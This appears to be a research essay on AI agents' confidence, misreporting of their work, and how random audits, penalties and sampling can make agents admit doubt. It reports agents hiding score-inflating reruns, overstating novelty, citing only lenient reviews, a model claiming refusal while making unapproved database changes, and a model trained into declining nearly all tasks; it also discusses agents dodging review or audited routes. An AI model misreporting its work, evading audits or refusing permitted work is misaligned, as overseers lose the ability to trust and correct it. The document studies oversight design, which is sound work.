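*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have a sense of confidence that affects what they do. The researchers turned short factual questions from SimpleQA into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Four models first had to answer every question, and the researchers computed each model's confidence from its output probabilities. They then asked the questions again with an option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of them. Its choice depended mostly on its confidence in the first round, which had about ten times the effect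 of question difficulty or any other factor tested. When its confidence was 77%, it was about as likely to answer as to decline.

The researchers tested whether confidence caused the choice by altering the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They compared the model's internal activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted the average difference while it worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when they pushed its confidence down hardest and 7.0% when they pushed it up hardest. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift in the model's confidence in its answers, and about a quarter from a change in how readily it declined at a given level of confidence.

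However, the signal in Gemma's internal activity just before it answered was a poor guide to whether it was right. It separated right answers from wrong ones in only 59% of pairings, where chance would give 50%. The confidence computed from GPT-4o's output probabilities did much better, at 90%. In all four models, the model's verbal rating of its own answer also helped to predict whether it would decline, even though these ratings were worse than the computed confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones.

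In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) gave nine open models questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Each model could either answer alone or call a tool for help. Just before a model finished reasoning, the researchers inserted a first-person sentence expressing either confidence or doubt, then let the model continue. Models were more likely to call the tool after the sentence expressing doubt than after the one expressing confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

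But the inserted sentences were hardly better than chance at changing the right decisions. A change was well targeted if the model switched to calling the tool on a question it had got wrong without it, or switched to answering alone on a question it had got right without the tool. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%, only about 2 percentage points higher than if the same number of changes had been chosen at random.

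Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence guides its choices question by question, whereas Saxena and Upadhyay found choices that had little to do with competence. The results differ mainly because GPT-4o's confidence came from its own processing and varied between questions, while the inserted sentence was the same for every question. That sentence therefore carried no information about which questions the model would get wrong, and a model that always followed it would do no better than random selection.

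Altering Gemma's confidence was equally indiscriminate and had a similar result. The share of questions Gemma answered rose from 34% to 93%, but its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59% to 54%. In 17 of the 18 experiments where Saxena and Upadhyay inserted nothing, the open models called the tool more often on questions they had failed without it, but the median difference was under 6 points.

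Together, the studies suggest that models have a sense of confidence and act on it, but that it is often only loosely related to whether they are right. Some confident errors therefore come from an agent that had no useful sign it might be wrong. Others could come from an agent that had such a sign and left it out of its report, although neither study gave the models an incentive to do this.

### Finished work that agents oversold

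A test by the research group Epoch AI provides unusually good evidence of a gap between what agents recognised and what they reported. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a new way of training models. The group compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither agent had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustments, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

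Both agents reported better results than they had earned. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Both recognised in their working notes that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its final write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

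Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. The agents described their techniques in detail without making clear how little they contributed, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got a higher score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it evidently remembered from training, and it didn't mention that method in its write-up either. Most of the statements were not directly false, but a reviewer who read only the write-ups would have been misled, and the researchers had to check each result themselves.

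Owen and Bye don't claim to know why this happened. They consider intentional cheating, genuine confusion and incoherent behaviour all possible. But the notes show that the agents had noticed the problem, which rules out one innocent explanation for the missing reruns.

Developers have reported related behaviour in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that, according to OpenAI's system card, Sol sometimes cheats. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the same card that the model has "a lying problem".

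Rates of dishonest reporting differ greatly between models. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Fable 5 reports that 4.6% of the model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 is also the model that played down its reruns in Epoch AI's test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

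Agents can also hedge too much. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents spent up to six days on research questions from unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers, and one found the writing "dense and heavily hedged". Such hedging can also defeat a confidence threshold, because caveats on every claim don't show a reviewer which claims to check. The agents also cited review results selectively. When automated review tools disagreed about the drafts, the agents cited the most lenient one in their final reports. The researchers' own account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls the findings tentative and describes plans for a larger sample.

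### From winning tasks to avoiding review

A confident report wins the agent a task in the Confidence Game, and it lets a step pass without being read in confidence-based review. In both cases, the agent may benefit from sounding sure, and the person relying on the report can't see the agent's true estimate. A confident error can also be bad luck in both cases. Honest agents make such errors too, so finding one doesn't prove that the agent hid a doubt.

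Agents may be more tempted to overstate their confidence under confidence-based review than in the game, because a confident report also helps to hide the result. In the game, the user sees how the agent did on every task she delegates, so each bluff risks a visible failure. The agent can keep a likely failure out of sight only by reporting low confidence and giving up the fee. Under confidence-based review, the agent can avoid a reviewer by reporting high confidence instead of low. Fear of discovery restrains a patient agent in the game, but it is mostly missing under this kind of review, except for errors that come to light later, for instance when a program crashes.

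This is an argument by analogy, and none of these studies tested it. A direct test would have an agent work through the same steps twice, once when reporting low confidence led to a review that left it worse off and once when the report had no consequences. The mathematics experiment comes close, but it offered a fee for being used instead of a way to avoid review, and its prompt assigned the strategic role. In Epoch AI's test, the agents left out facts that would have weakened their results, but they weren't deciding which steps a reviewer would see.

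It is also unclear what a deployed agent gains from avoiding review. Agents don't usually collect fees, and many start each session with no memory of their reputation. But developers earn money when people use their models, and they may reward a model in training for finishing work without asking for help. Arghal and colleagues point out that nobody has to design such an aim, since earlier research has linked training on human feedback to flattery and manipulation. An agent that learned in training to hide its doubts might keep doing so even where it gained nothing.

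The user in the game can't inspect work at random or penalise a false report, and the failure of honest reporting depends on those limits. A supervisor of AI agents can do both. In the earlier example, the agent had grounds for doubt on 130 of its confident errors, and we can't tell from current evidence in how many of those cases a real agent would hide its doubt for gain. Random audits would find the same share of these errors whatever the agent's motive. But the prospect of an audit can make the agent more candid only if the agent, or the process that trains it, responds to the audit's consequences.

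## How random audits change the incentive to admit doubt

Random audits give an agent a reason to admit its doubts. The strength of that reason depends on the audit rate, the penalty for a hidden error and the treatment of admitted errors. Economists worked out most of the theory for taxpayers, borrowers and polluters, who respond to money. The theory applies to an AI agent only to the extent that the agent or its training responds to penalties.

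### The flagging condition

Take an agent that reports whatever costs it least. Let q now be its own estimate of the chance that a step is wrong. If it flags the step, it gets a review, which costs it c, perhaps in delay or in a lower rating for needing help. If it reports high confidence instead, it pays a penalty, L, but only if the step is wrong, an auditor happens to pick it and the auditor sees the error. With an audit rate of a and a detection probability of d, hiding the doubt costs a × d × q × L on average, so flagging is cheaper when

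a × d × q × L > c.

Without audits, a is zero and flagging never pays, even when the agent is certain that the step is wrong. Let c be 1, L be 100 and d be 0.8. At an audit rate of 1%, hiding a step that is certain to be wrong costs 0.8 on average. This is still less than the cost of a review, so the agent flags nothing. The rate has to pass 1.25% before it flags even those steps. At 5%, it flags steps with more than a 25% chance of being wrong, and at 12.5%, those with more than a 10% chance. (If an audit also costs the agent c, as a review does, the 25% falls to about 24%.)

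In the earlier example, the agent that suppressed its uncertainty stopped flagging 800 steps, of which 130 were wrong. Suppose it gives each of these steps about a 16% chance of being wrong. At a 5% audit rate, the expected loss from hiding one of these doubts is 0.65, and the agent keeps hiding them. At 12.5%, the expected loss is about 1.6, so it flags all 800 steps. The agent switches at an audit rate of about 7.7%. A real agent's doubts would vary from step to step, so its flags would increase more gradually as the audit rate rose, starting with the steps it thought most likely to be wrong.

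The audit rate and the penalty affect the agent's incentive only through their product. A supervisor could audit 1% of steps instead of 12.5%, raise the penalty from 100 to 1,250, and leave the agent's threshold at 10%. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that, because checks cost money and fines don't, the cheapest way to deter crime is a rare check with the highest possible fine. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) builds on his argument. Replacing audits with larger penalties works only if a larger penalty has a proportionally larger effect, which is doubtful for a language model.

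### Leniency for admitted errors

A reviewer who reads a flagged step may find that it really is wrong. Suppose the agent then pays a penalty, F, and that reviewers find every error in a flagged step because the flag tells them where to look. Flagging now costs c + q × F on average, so it pays only when

a × d × q × L > c + q × F.

If F equals L, no audit rate can satisfy this. Even if the supervisor audited every step and missed nothing, the agent's expected loss would be q × L for hiding and c + q × L for flagging, so it would still be better off by c if it hid its doubt. A supervisor who wants the agent to admit doubt has to treat admitted errors more leniently than hidden ones. The table shows the probability of error above which the agent is better off flagging a step, with c, L and d as before.

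| Audit rate | F = 0 | F = 2 | F = 5 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | never | never | never | never |
| 5% | 25% | 50% | never | never |
| 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 20% | never |
| 25% | 5% | 5.6% | 6.7% | never |
| 100% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | never |

At low audit rates, the penalty for an admitted error must be much smaller than the penalty for a hidden one. With a 5% audit rate, a penalty of 3 for an admitted error is enough to stop the agent from flagging at all, even when the penalty for a hidden error is 100. Ordinary feedback often penalizes both equally (F = L), as when answers are graded only right or wrong, or when a user gives every failure the same low rating.

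Kaplow and Shavell derived a similar condition for people and firms that report their own violations, such as spills of hazardous substances. If an authority examines people with probability p and fines offenders an amount s, an offender confesses only if the fine for confessing is no more than p × s. With a 5% chance of a $1,000 fine, the fine for confessing can be at most $50. This condition omits q because offenders know what they did, whereas an agent often only suspects an error.

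Kaplow and Shavell show that leniency needn't encourage offences. If the fine for confessing is exactly p × s, an offence costs $50 on average with or without a confession, so the same people commit it. The authority also saves money because it doesn't have to examine people who confess.

The first of these results suggests setting F as high as possible without discouraging flags, so that an agent still has a reason to avoid errors. The saving doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's flag leads to a review rather than replacing one. The supervisor gains reviews that are better aimed at errors. About 16% of the 800 steps in the example were wrong, compared with under 2% of all unflagged steps.

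### Flagging everything

Audits can also make an agent flag too many steps. If a review has almost no downside for the agent, or the penalty for a hidden error is huge, its best strategy is to flag nearly every step. Reviewers then face the whole workload again and can't use the flags to decide where to look.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, saw something similar when they rewarded a small programming model for declining tasks. The model earned 1 point for a right solution, 0.1 for declining and nothing for a wrong solution, so declining was the better choice only when the chance of success was below 10%. By the end of training, it declined 97.5% of the test tasks and solved 1.5%, which gave it a low error rate but made it useless. It also declined all 400 tasks in a second set.

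A supervisor can guard against this by keeping the agent's threshold for flagging a step close to its own threshold for reviewing one. The agent flags a step when q is above c/(a × d × L). If a review is worthwhile for the supervisor whenever a step has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, the numbers used above give the agent the same threshold at an audit rate of 12.5%. Doubling the rate to 25% would lower the agent's threshold to 5%, unless the supervisor also halved the penalty or doubled the cost of flagging.

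Incentives can't usefully get the honest agent to flag its 50 confident errors, because it can't distinguish them from the 8,950 steps it was confident about and got right. A penalty large enough to make it flag the errors would make it flag all 9,000 steps.

False alarms, in which auditors impose the penalty L for a step that is actually right, make excessive flagging more likely. With c at 1, L at 100 and an audit rate of 12.5%, a false alarm rate of 2% lowers the agent's threshold for flagging from 10% to about 7.7%. At a false alarm rate of 8%, the expected penalty for not flagging a step equals c, the loss from flagging it, even if the step is certain to be right. The agent therefore flags any step it doubts at all. Auditors who aren't sure that a step is wrong should be slow to penalise it.

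### Auditing the reports a liar would choose

The economic theory of such checks began with lending. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes a firm that knows how well its project did and an investor who can find out only through a costly audit. When the investor doesn't audit, the payment can't depend on the firm's profit, because the firm would report whatever profit led to the smallest payment. The best contract without random audits is therefore a simple debt, in which the firm pays a fixed sum if it did well and faces an audit if it reports that it did badly.

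Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. Suppose a successful firm has 100 and owes 50. A firm that reports failure pays only 20, but it loses all 100 if an audit shows that it lied. If the investor audits a share π of the failure reports, a successful firm that lies loses 20 + 80π on average. This is more than the 50 it owes once π passes 37.5%, so an investor who audits every failure report does over two and a half times as many audits as are needed to keep firms honest.

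In *Samurai Accountant* (1987), Border and Sobel extend the theory to a tax collector who sets the taxes, audit rates and penalties but can never take more than a taxpayer owns. In the most efficient schemes, the audit rate falls as reported wealth rises, and the collector never audits the highest report. Honest taxpayers are never worse off after an audit and usually get a rebate. Similarly, an agent could receive a small reward whenever an audit confirms a step it marked as confident, which would also discourage needless flags.

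In these models, the auditor checks low reports because a liar would report low. When people gain by claiming more, the auditor should check high claims instead. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies applicants who can exaggerate to get a larger benefit, and an authority that announces an audit rate for each kind of claim. In its simplest example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the authority audits the larger claims at rate p, an applicant who qualifies for 1 gets 2 − 4p on average by lying and 1 by telling the truth.

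Applicants therefore gain by lying when the audit rate p is below 25%. As p rises past that threshold, everyone who can lie stops doing so, and the authority's payoff, after subtracting 1 for each audit, jumps from 0.25 per applicant to almost 1.88. Raising the rate further only adds audits, since there are no lies left to deter. Auditing the smaller claims would achieve nothing, however often it was done, because nobody gains by making them falsely.

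An agent that wants to avoid review has a reason to fake high confidence, so reviewing only the steps it flags as uncertain won't deter it from lying. Reviewing those steps is still useful because it can fix honest errors. Das and colleagues' model leaves out this benefit and includes only audits that expose lies. Auditing unflagged steps as well gives the agent a reason to keep flagging its doubts.

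Das and colleagues prove that a supervisor who adjusts audit rates to the mix of reports, for instance by auditing everything when flags suddenly become rare, does no better than one who keeps the rates fixed, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. Their proof assumes a large population in which no single applicant can change the mix, so it may not hold for one agent that makes thousands of reports.

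The model also assumes that applicants know exactly what they qualify for and that audits never err. Neither is true of agents and their reviewers, so a real agent wouldn't switch so sharply from lying to honesty. Auditing enough to make everyone honest isn't always worthwhile, either. In one of the simulations, when nearly all the applicants qualified for the highest payment, the authority did best by letting everyone claim it. Similarly, if an agent seldom has a doubt worth reporting, the audits needed to reveal it may be a greater burden than the errors they would prevent.

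### When the auditor also has a choice

So far the supervisor has fixed an audit rate and kept to it. In an inspection game, the auditor also decides each time whether an audit is worthwhile. If agents are always honest, audits find nothing and the auditor stops. Agents can then hide their doubts safely, and when they start to do so, audits become worthwhile again. Neither side can settle on one action, so in the only equilibrium, both choose at random.

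Agarwal and colleagues work out this equilibrium for a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to send them for a full check. The solver gains something by misbehaving and loses something if the auditor catches it. In equilibrium,

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / penalty if caught,

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

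Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. The auditor audits just often enough that the solver expects no gain from misbehaving, and the solver misbehaves just often enough that the auditor expects no gain from auditing. For example, suppose the solver gains 1 by misbehaving and each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, with no further loss for a false alarm. The solver's penalty for being caught and the auditor's reward for catching it both start at 10.

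| | Starting values | Penalty doubled | Reward for a catch doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Answers that misbehave | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Misbehaving answers that escape audit, as a share of all answers | 9% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

In theory, doubling the penalty doesn't reduce misbehaviour. It halves the number of audits, so slightly more misbehaviour goes undetected. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch works much better, because the auditor then has a reason to keep checking even when misbehaviour is rare. People only partly follow this theory. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues reviewed, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but they also deterred offenders more than the equilibrium predicts.

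Das and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about penalties. In their model, a higher penalty can never hurt the authority, because the authority can save money by auditing proportionally less without changing the applicants' incentives. The results differ because their authority commits to its audit rate in advance, while the auditor in an inspection game chooses whatever is best for it at the time. A supervisor who raises the penalty for hidden errors therefore also needs to commit to an audit rate, or the higher penalty may just lead to fewer audits.

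Keeping to an audit rate is harder than announcing it. Border and Sobel point out that a tax collector whose scheme makes everyone honest already knows what each audit will find, and must pay a rebate when the audit confirms it. This is less of a problem with AI agents, because even an honest agent makes some confident errors. But audits find few of them, only two or three in about 450 audits of the honest agent in the example. A manager who wanted to save money would be tempted to cut the rate, which would give agents less reason to stay honest.

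Pollrich (2017) notes in *Mediated audits* that outsiders also find it hard to tell whether an auditor is following a random policy. Townsend imagined a machine, such as an urn, that both sides knew would produce audits with the agreed probabilities. Such a machine is fairly easy to build in software. The program that routes an agent's work can draw a random number for each step and keep a log that a third party can inspect, although whoever controls the program can still change the rate.

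Another remedy is to give the decision to someone with different incentives. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) considers a government that can't bind itself to an audit policy. Such a government can do as well as one that can bind itself if it hands the policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. It does less well if it keeps the authority and promises to act on the same totals. For AI agents, this is an argument against letting the team that benefits when the agents work faster control the audit rate.

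### A solver and an auditor trained together

Agarwal and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming, to play these roles. The solver either wrote a Python program for a task or declined. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined. The researchers then checked the program against trusted tests and rewarded both models according to the combined outcome.

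A controller varied the rewards during training by choosing among eight schemes, some of which rewarded the auditor more for finding bugs or penalised the solver more for being caught. After each round of training, it scored the pair on separate tasks and favoured the schemes that had recently worked well. The score was 1 for a correct program that raised no alarm, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug that nobody caught.

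The researchers count every wrong program the solver submitted as a hallucination. The table gives hallucinations as a share of all responses on tasks the models hadn't trained on.

| Training method | Wrong programs submitted |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

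The changing rewards led to 52% fewer wrong programs than the best alternative. Much of the drop came from the solver declining tasks it was likely to fail. When the researchers made it attempt every task, it failed 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it submitted 32% fewer wrong programs than the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, but it declined so often that it also solved fewer problems.

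The fixed default rewards failed as inspection games predict. The auditor earned 1 for exposing a bug, lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, and lost nothing by declining. As the solver improved and bugs became rarer, the auditor stopped trying, and at a check partway through training it was declining 99.7% of the time. The solver then had little reason to be careful. It lost 1 for a wrong program if the auditor caught it, but otherwise earned 0.1, the same as for declining, so without a working auditor a guess could never score worse than an honest refusal.

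This experiment suggests that rewards that depend on whether a model is caught can teach it to hold back when it is likely to be wrong. The evidence is limited because each method had only one training run and the model was small. The experiment also didn't test random audits, because the auditor saw every program the solver submitted.

Agarwal and colleagues propose random audits for work that has no trusted tests. An expensive judge, such as a human expert, would check every answer that the auditor flagged and a random share of the rest. The random selection would be hidden from both the solver model and the auditor model. If the judge found an error in an unflagged answer, both models could be penalised, so the auditor would gain nothing by leaving an error unflagged. The researchers warn that this guarantees only some chance of exposure. Whether it deters misbehaviour still depends on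 the size of the penalty and the accuracy of the judge.

### What a penalty means to a model

A language model has no money, so it can't be fined like a taxpayer, and a penalty recorded in a log changes nothing by itself. Agarwal and colleagues therefore define an agent as having an incentive to do something only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. A model can have such an incentive without thinking about rewards.

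If penalties work through training, how often they occur may matter more than their size. Agarwal and colleagues' training method compares eight attempts at the same task and strengthens the ones that scored better than the rest. Suppose the agent hides an error in all eight attempts and d is 0.8. At least one attempt is penalized in 57% of groups at a 12.5% audit rate, but in only 6% at a 1% rate. If the agent had flagged its doubt in one attempt in a group without penalties, that attempt would have scored worse than the others, so training would discourage flagging.

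Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,250 would do little to make up for this, because the method scales each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Becker's approach of combining rare checks with severe fines therefore works badly in this kind of training. A developer can avoid the problem by auditing far more often in training than in deployment. With an answer key, the developer can check every answer and use a proper scoring rule to reward honest confidence directly. Random audits are more useful in training when fully checking every attempt is too expensive.

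Audits of a deployed agent affect the model only if the developer uses the results to train later versions. The company that audits the agent is often a customer of that developer, and its findings won't change the version already in use.

After an audit exposes hidden errors, a customer can require approval for more kinds of action, send more steps to review or switch to another model. These measures limit the damage even if the agent is indifferent to them. They may also influence developers, who lose business when customers restrict or replace their agents.

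An agent might also respond to audits because they interfere with its own goals, such as finishing a task without interruption. Telling it about the audits could then affect its reports immediately. The evidence that models respond sensibly to stated penalties is mixed. Kalai and colleagues told models about a penalty for errors, but the models still guessed too often, and the model in the Confidence Game misjudged its payoffs. Neither experiment involved audits. An announced audit rate would probably affect what an agent reports, but the flagging formula may predict the size of that effect poorly.

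### Thin audits and concentrated ones

Even an agent that responds fully to penalties will ignore an audit rate that is too low. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes this point about drivers. If a few police officers could be anywhere, the risk of being caught on any one road may be too small to slow anybody down, but drivers will at least slow down on roads the police announce they will watch. Lazear mainly applies this reasoning to schools, where it suggests that pupils who find learning hard need to know exactly what a test will cover.

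*The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which each taxpayer can gain $100 by falsely claiming a deduction, and the penalty is $1,000. If the tax authority can audit only 6% of people, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit 12% of the people whose names begin with A to M and nobody else, the expected penalty for that half is $120 and they stop cheating. The other half still cheat, so cheating falls by half with the same number of audits.

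The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose its supervisor can audit 5% of unflagged steps, and the agent has 800 doubtful steps, each of which it thinks has a 16% chance of being wrong. If the supervisor audits at 5% everywhere, the agent flags nothing. If the supervisor instead audits 12.5% of the unflagged steps in two fifths of the work, such as the steps that touch a database, and tells the agent this, the agent flags its doubts in that part. If its doubts are evenly spread, it flags about 320 steps, about 52 of which are wrong.

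Concentrating audits has less of an advantage when doubts vary in strength, because a 5% audit rate everywhere would still lead agents to admit doubt about steps with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Lando and Shavell likewise find that concentration is always best when resources are below a critical level, but not necessarily above it. They conclude that an authority has no reason to concentrate audits if it can buy more at a constant price, because a rate worth paying for in one place is then worth paying for everywhere.

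Concentrating audits works only if the people affected know about it. If the tax authority kept its choice of letters secret, everyone would assume a 6% risk and cheat. It also fails if people can switch to something audited less, as when drivers avoid a patrolled road by taking another. An agent that could make the same change through a database or a file might learn to use whichever was audited less.

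A supervisor can also concentrate audits in time. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that short periods of intense policing at random times can be part of the best strategy, and finds support for the theory in traffic data from the Belgian police. For AI agents, a supervisor could choose sessions at random and tell the agent at the start of each one that the audit rate will be high. The agent would still not know which of its steps an auditor would read.

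Concentrating audits has a drawback that matters more to someone supervising an agent than to the police. A supervisor who audits only database work learns nothing about confident errors anywhere else, and one of the main reasons for random audits is to measure what the threshold misses. But the supervisor can keep some audits everywhere without giving up much concentration. In the example, auditing all other work at 1% would leave enough audits to cover about 35% of the work at 12.5%, instead of 40%. The 1% rate would be too low to make the agent flag anything, but it would give the supervisor a rough estimate of the errors the agent was hiding in that work.

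## How many confident steps to check

The audit rate sets an agent's risk of being caught, but the precision of a supervisor's estimate of how often confident steps are wrong depends mainly on the number of checks. A random sample of 300 steps gives nearly as precise an estimate for a million steps as for 10,000, although the audit rate falls from 3% to 0.03%. With the penalties used earlier, a 0.03% rate wouldn't persuade an agent to admit any doubt. A supervisor therefore needs enough checks to measure confident errors and a high enough rate to discourage them.

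### How financial auditors sample

Auditors can't check every invoice in a large company, so they check some and draw conclusions about the rest. In the United States they follow *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The British and Irish audit regulators publish their own editions of an international standard as *ISA (UK) 530* (FRC, 2025) and *ISA (Ireland) 530* (IAASA, 2022).

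An auditor starts by choosing the population, the full set of items the conclusion will cover. To measure confident errors, a supervisor would choose all the unflagged steps as the population. A poor choice can make some errors impossible to find. For example, an auditor who samples recorded purchases will never find a purchase that the company left out of its records, so the PCAOB suggests sampling later payments instead. Similarly, one agent in Epoch AI's test didn't mention its repeated training runs in its write-up, so no sample of statements from that write-up would have revealed them.

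The auditor also sets a tolerable rate, the highest error rate at which the auditor can still rely on the company's procedures. The PCAOB considers 5% or less reasonable when the auditor will rely heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support it. These figures are too lenient for many agents. If a confident error costs 100 times as much as a review, the tolerable rate is about 1%, because above that rate reviewing every step would be cheaper.

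A sample can contain proportionally more or fewer errors than the population, which can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. Auditors call this sampling risk, and they worry most about accepting accounts that are badly wrong. In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable error rate is 5% and an auditor finds no errors in 60 items. The auditor may accept this result, since a population with a 5% error rate would produce no errors in a sample that size less than 5% of the time. With two errors, the sample's error rate is only 3.3%, but the auditor may decide that the risk is too high, because a population with a 5% error rate would produce two errors or fewer about 42% of the time.

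Larger samples reduce sampling risk, but they don't help if reviewers can't recognise an error when they see it. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) compared databases before and after agents worked on them, and found that in 12 of 16 attempts at one task, Llama 3.3 70B made a change without the required approval while reporting that it had refused. A reviewer who read only the transcripts would have had little chance of noticing, however many attempts the sample included.

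Auditors may choose items at random or use their judgment. The FRC reserves the term "statistical sampling" for methods that select items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the results. The PCAOB accepts either approach, but it expects a judgmental sample to be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one. Picking items without a plan doesn't count as random selection, even if the auditor tries to avoid bias.

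A reviewer who uses judgmental selection, checking the agent's steps that look suspicious, may find more errors per check. But the results can't give a reliable estimate of the errors in the remaining steps, because nobody knows how likely each step was to be picked.

Under the FRC's auditing standards, an auditor who can't examine a selected item in any suitable way must count it as an error. A supervisor could apply the same rule to steps with missing logs, so that an agent whose logs often disappeared wouldn't seem more reliable than it was.

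### The chance of finding at least one error

Let p be the share of unflagged steps that are wrong. A randomly chosen step is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer notices with probability d, so one check finds an error with probability p × d. It finds nothing with probability 1 − p × d. If the supervisor makes n independent checks, the chance that all of them find nothing is (1 − p × d)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one error is

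1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding an error, the supervisor needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p × d).

The table gives the smallest whole number of checks that is enough.

| Error rate among unflagged steps | d = 1 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

Halving either the error rate or the share of errors that reviewers notice roughly doubles the number of checks needed. At an error rate of 1%, replacing a reviewer who notices half of the errors with one who notices 80% reduces the number of checks by 225.

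Veterinary scientists use the same formula to look for disease with imperfect tests. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applies it to tests of wild animals for a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use it to plan interviews that would show whether people at AI companies understand the research that AI has done for them. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend also looking for warning signs when failure rates are this low.

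In the 10,000-step example, the honest agent makes 50 errors in 9,000 unflagged steps, an error rate of about 0.56%. If reviewers recognize every error they check, 300 random checks have about an 81% chance of finding at least one. When the agent hides its uncertainty, it makes 180 errors in 9,800 unflagged steps, and the chance rises to over 99%. If reviewers recognize only 80% of the errors they check (d = 0.8), the chances are about 74% for the honest agent and 99% for the one that hides its uncertainty.

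Finding one error doesn't show that the agent has begun to hide its doubts, because an honest agent would usually produce one too. The number of errors is more informative. On average, 300 checks find 1.7 errors when the agent is honest and 5.5 when it hides its doubts. If the supervisor investigates whenever there are four or more errors, there is about an 80% chance of investigating an agent that hides its doubts and about a 9% chance of investigating an honest one. With 600 checks and a threshold of seven errors, the chances are about 92% and 5%.

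False alarms can spoil this comparison. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, notes that a different calculation is needed when a test is sometimes positive for healthy animals. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct steps, they report about three false alarms in 300 checks of the honest agent, almost twice the number of real errors. A second reviewer should therefore confirm each reported error before the supervisor counts it.

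Showing that an agent is good enough takes far more checks than finding one of its mistakes. Suppose the tolerable error rate is 1% and the supervisor accepts an agent only if 299 checks find no errors. This rule rarely accepts a bad agent, but it also rejects the honest agent about 81% of the time, even though its error rate is only 0.56%. To accept such an agent 80% of the time, while keeping a 5% risk of accepting one with a 1% error rate, the supervisor needs about 2,600 checks on a large body of work. IAASA likewise advises auditors to use larger samples when they expect higher error rates.

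Rare errors also weaken the guarantee behind the self-adjusting confidence threshold that Gibbs and colleagues propose. They prove that the share of errors escaping audit differs from the supervisor's target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / N,

where η sets how far the threshold moves after each error, γ is the audit rate for unflagged steps and N is the expected total number of errors. With η at 0.01 and γ at 5%, the limit is 120/N. After 200 errors, the guarantee still allows a gap of 60 percentage points, which is hardly a guarantee at all. After 12,000 errors, it allows a gap of only one point. Gibbs and colleagues offer a different measure of error for work in which mistakes are rare.

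### What a clean sample establishes

A supervisor who finds no errors in 300 checks can't conclude that there are none. By the rule of three, when none of n cases has had an error, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 3/n, which is 1% for 300 checks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to correct a similar mistake by surgeons, who reported series of operations without complications as if there were no risk.

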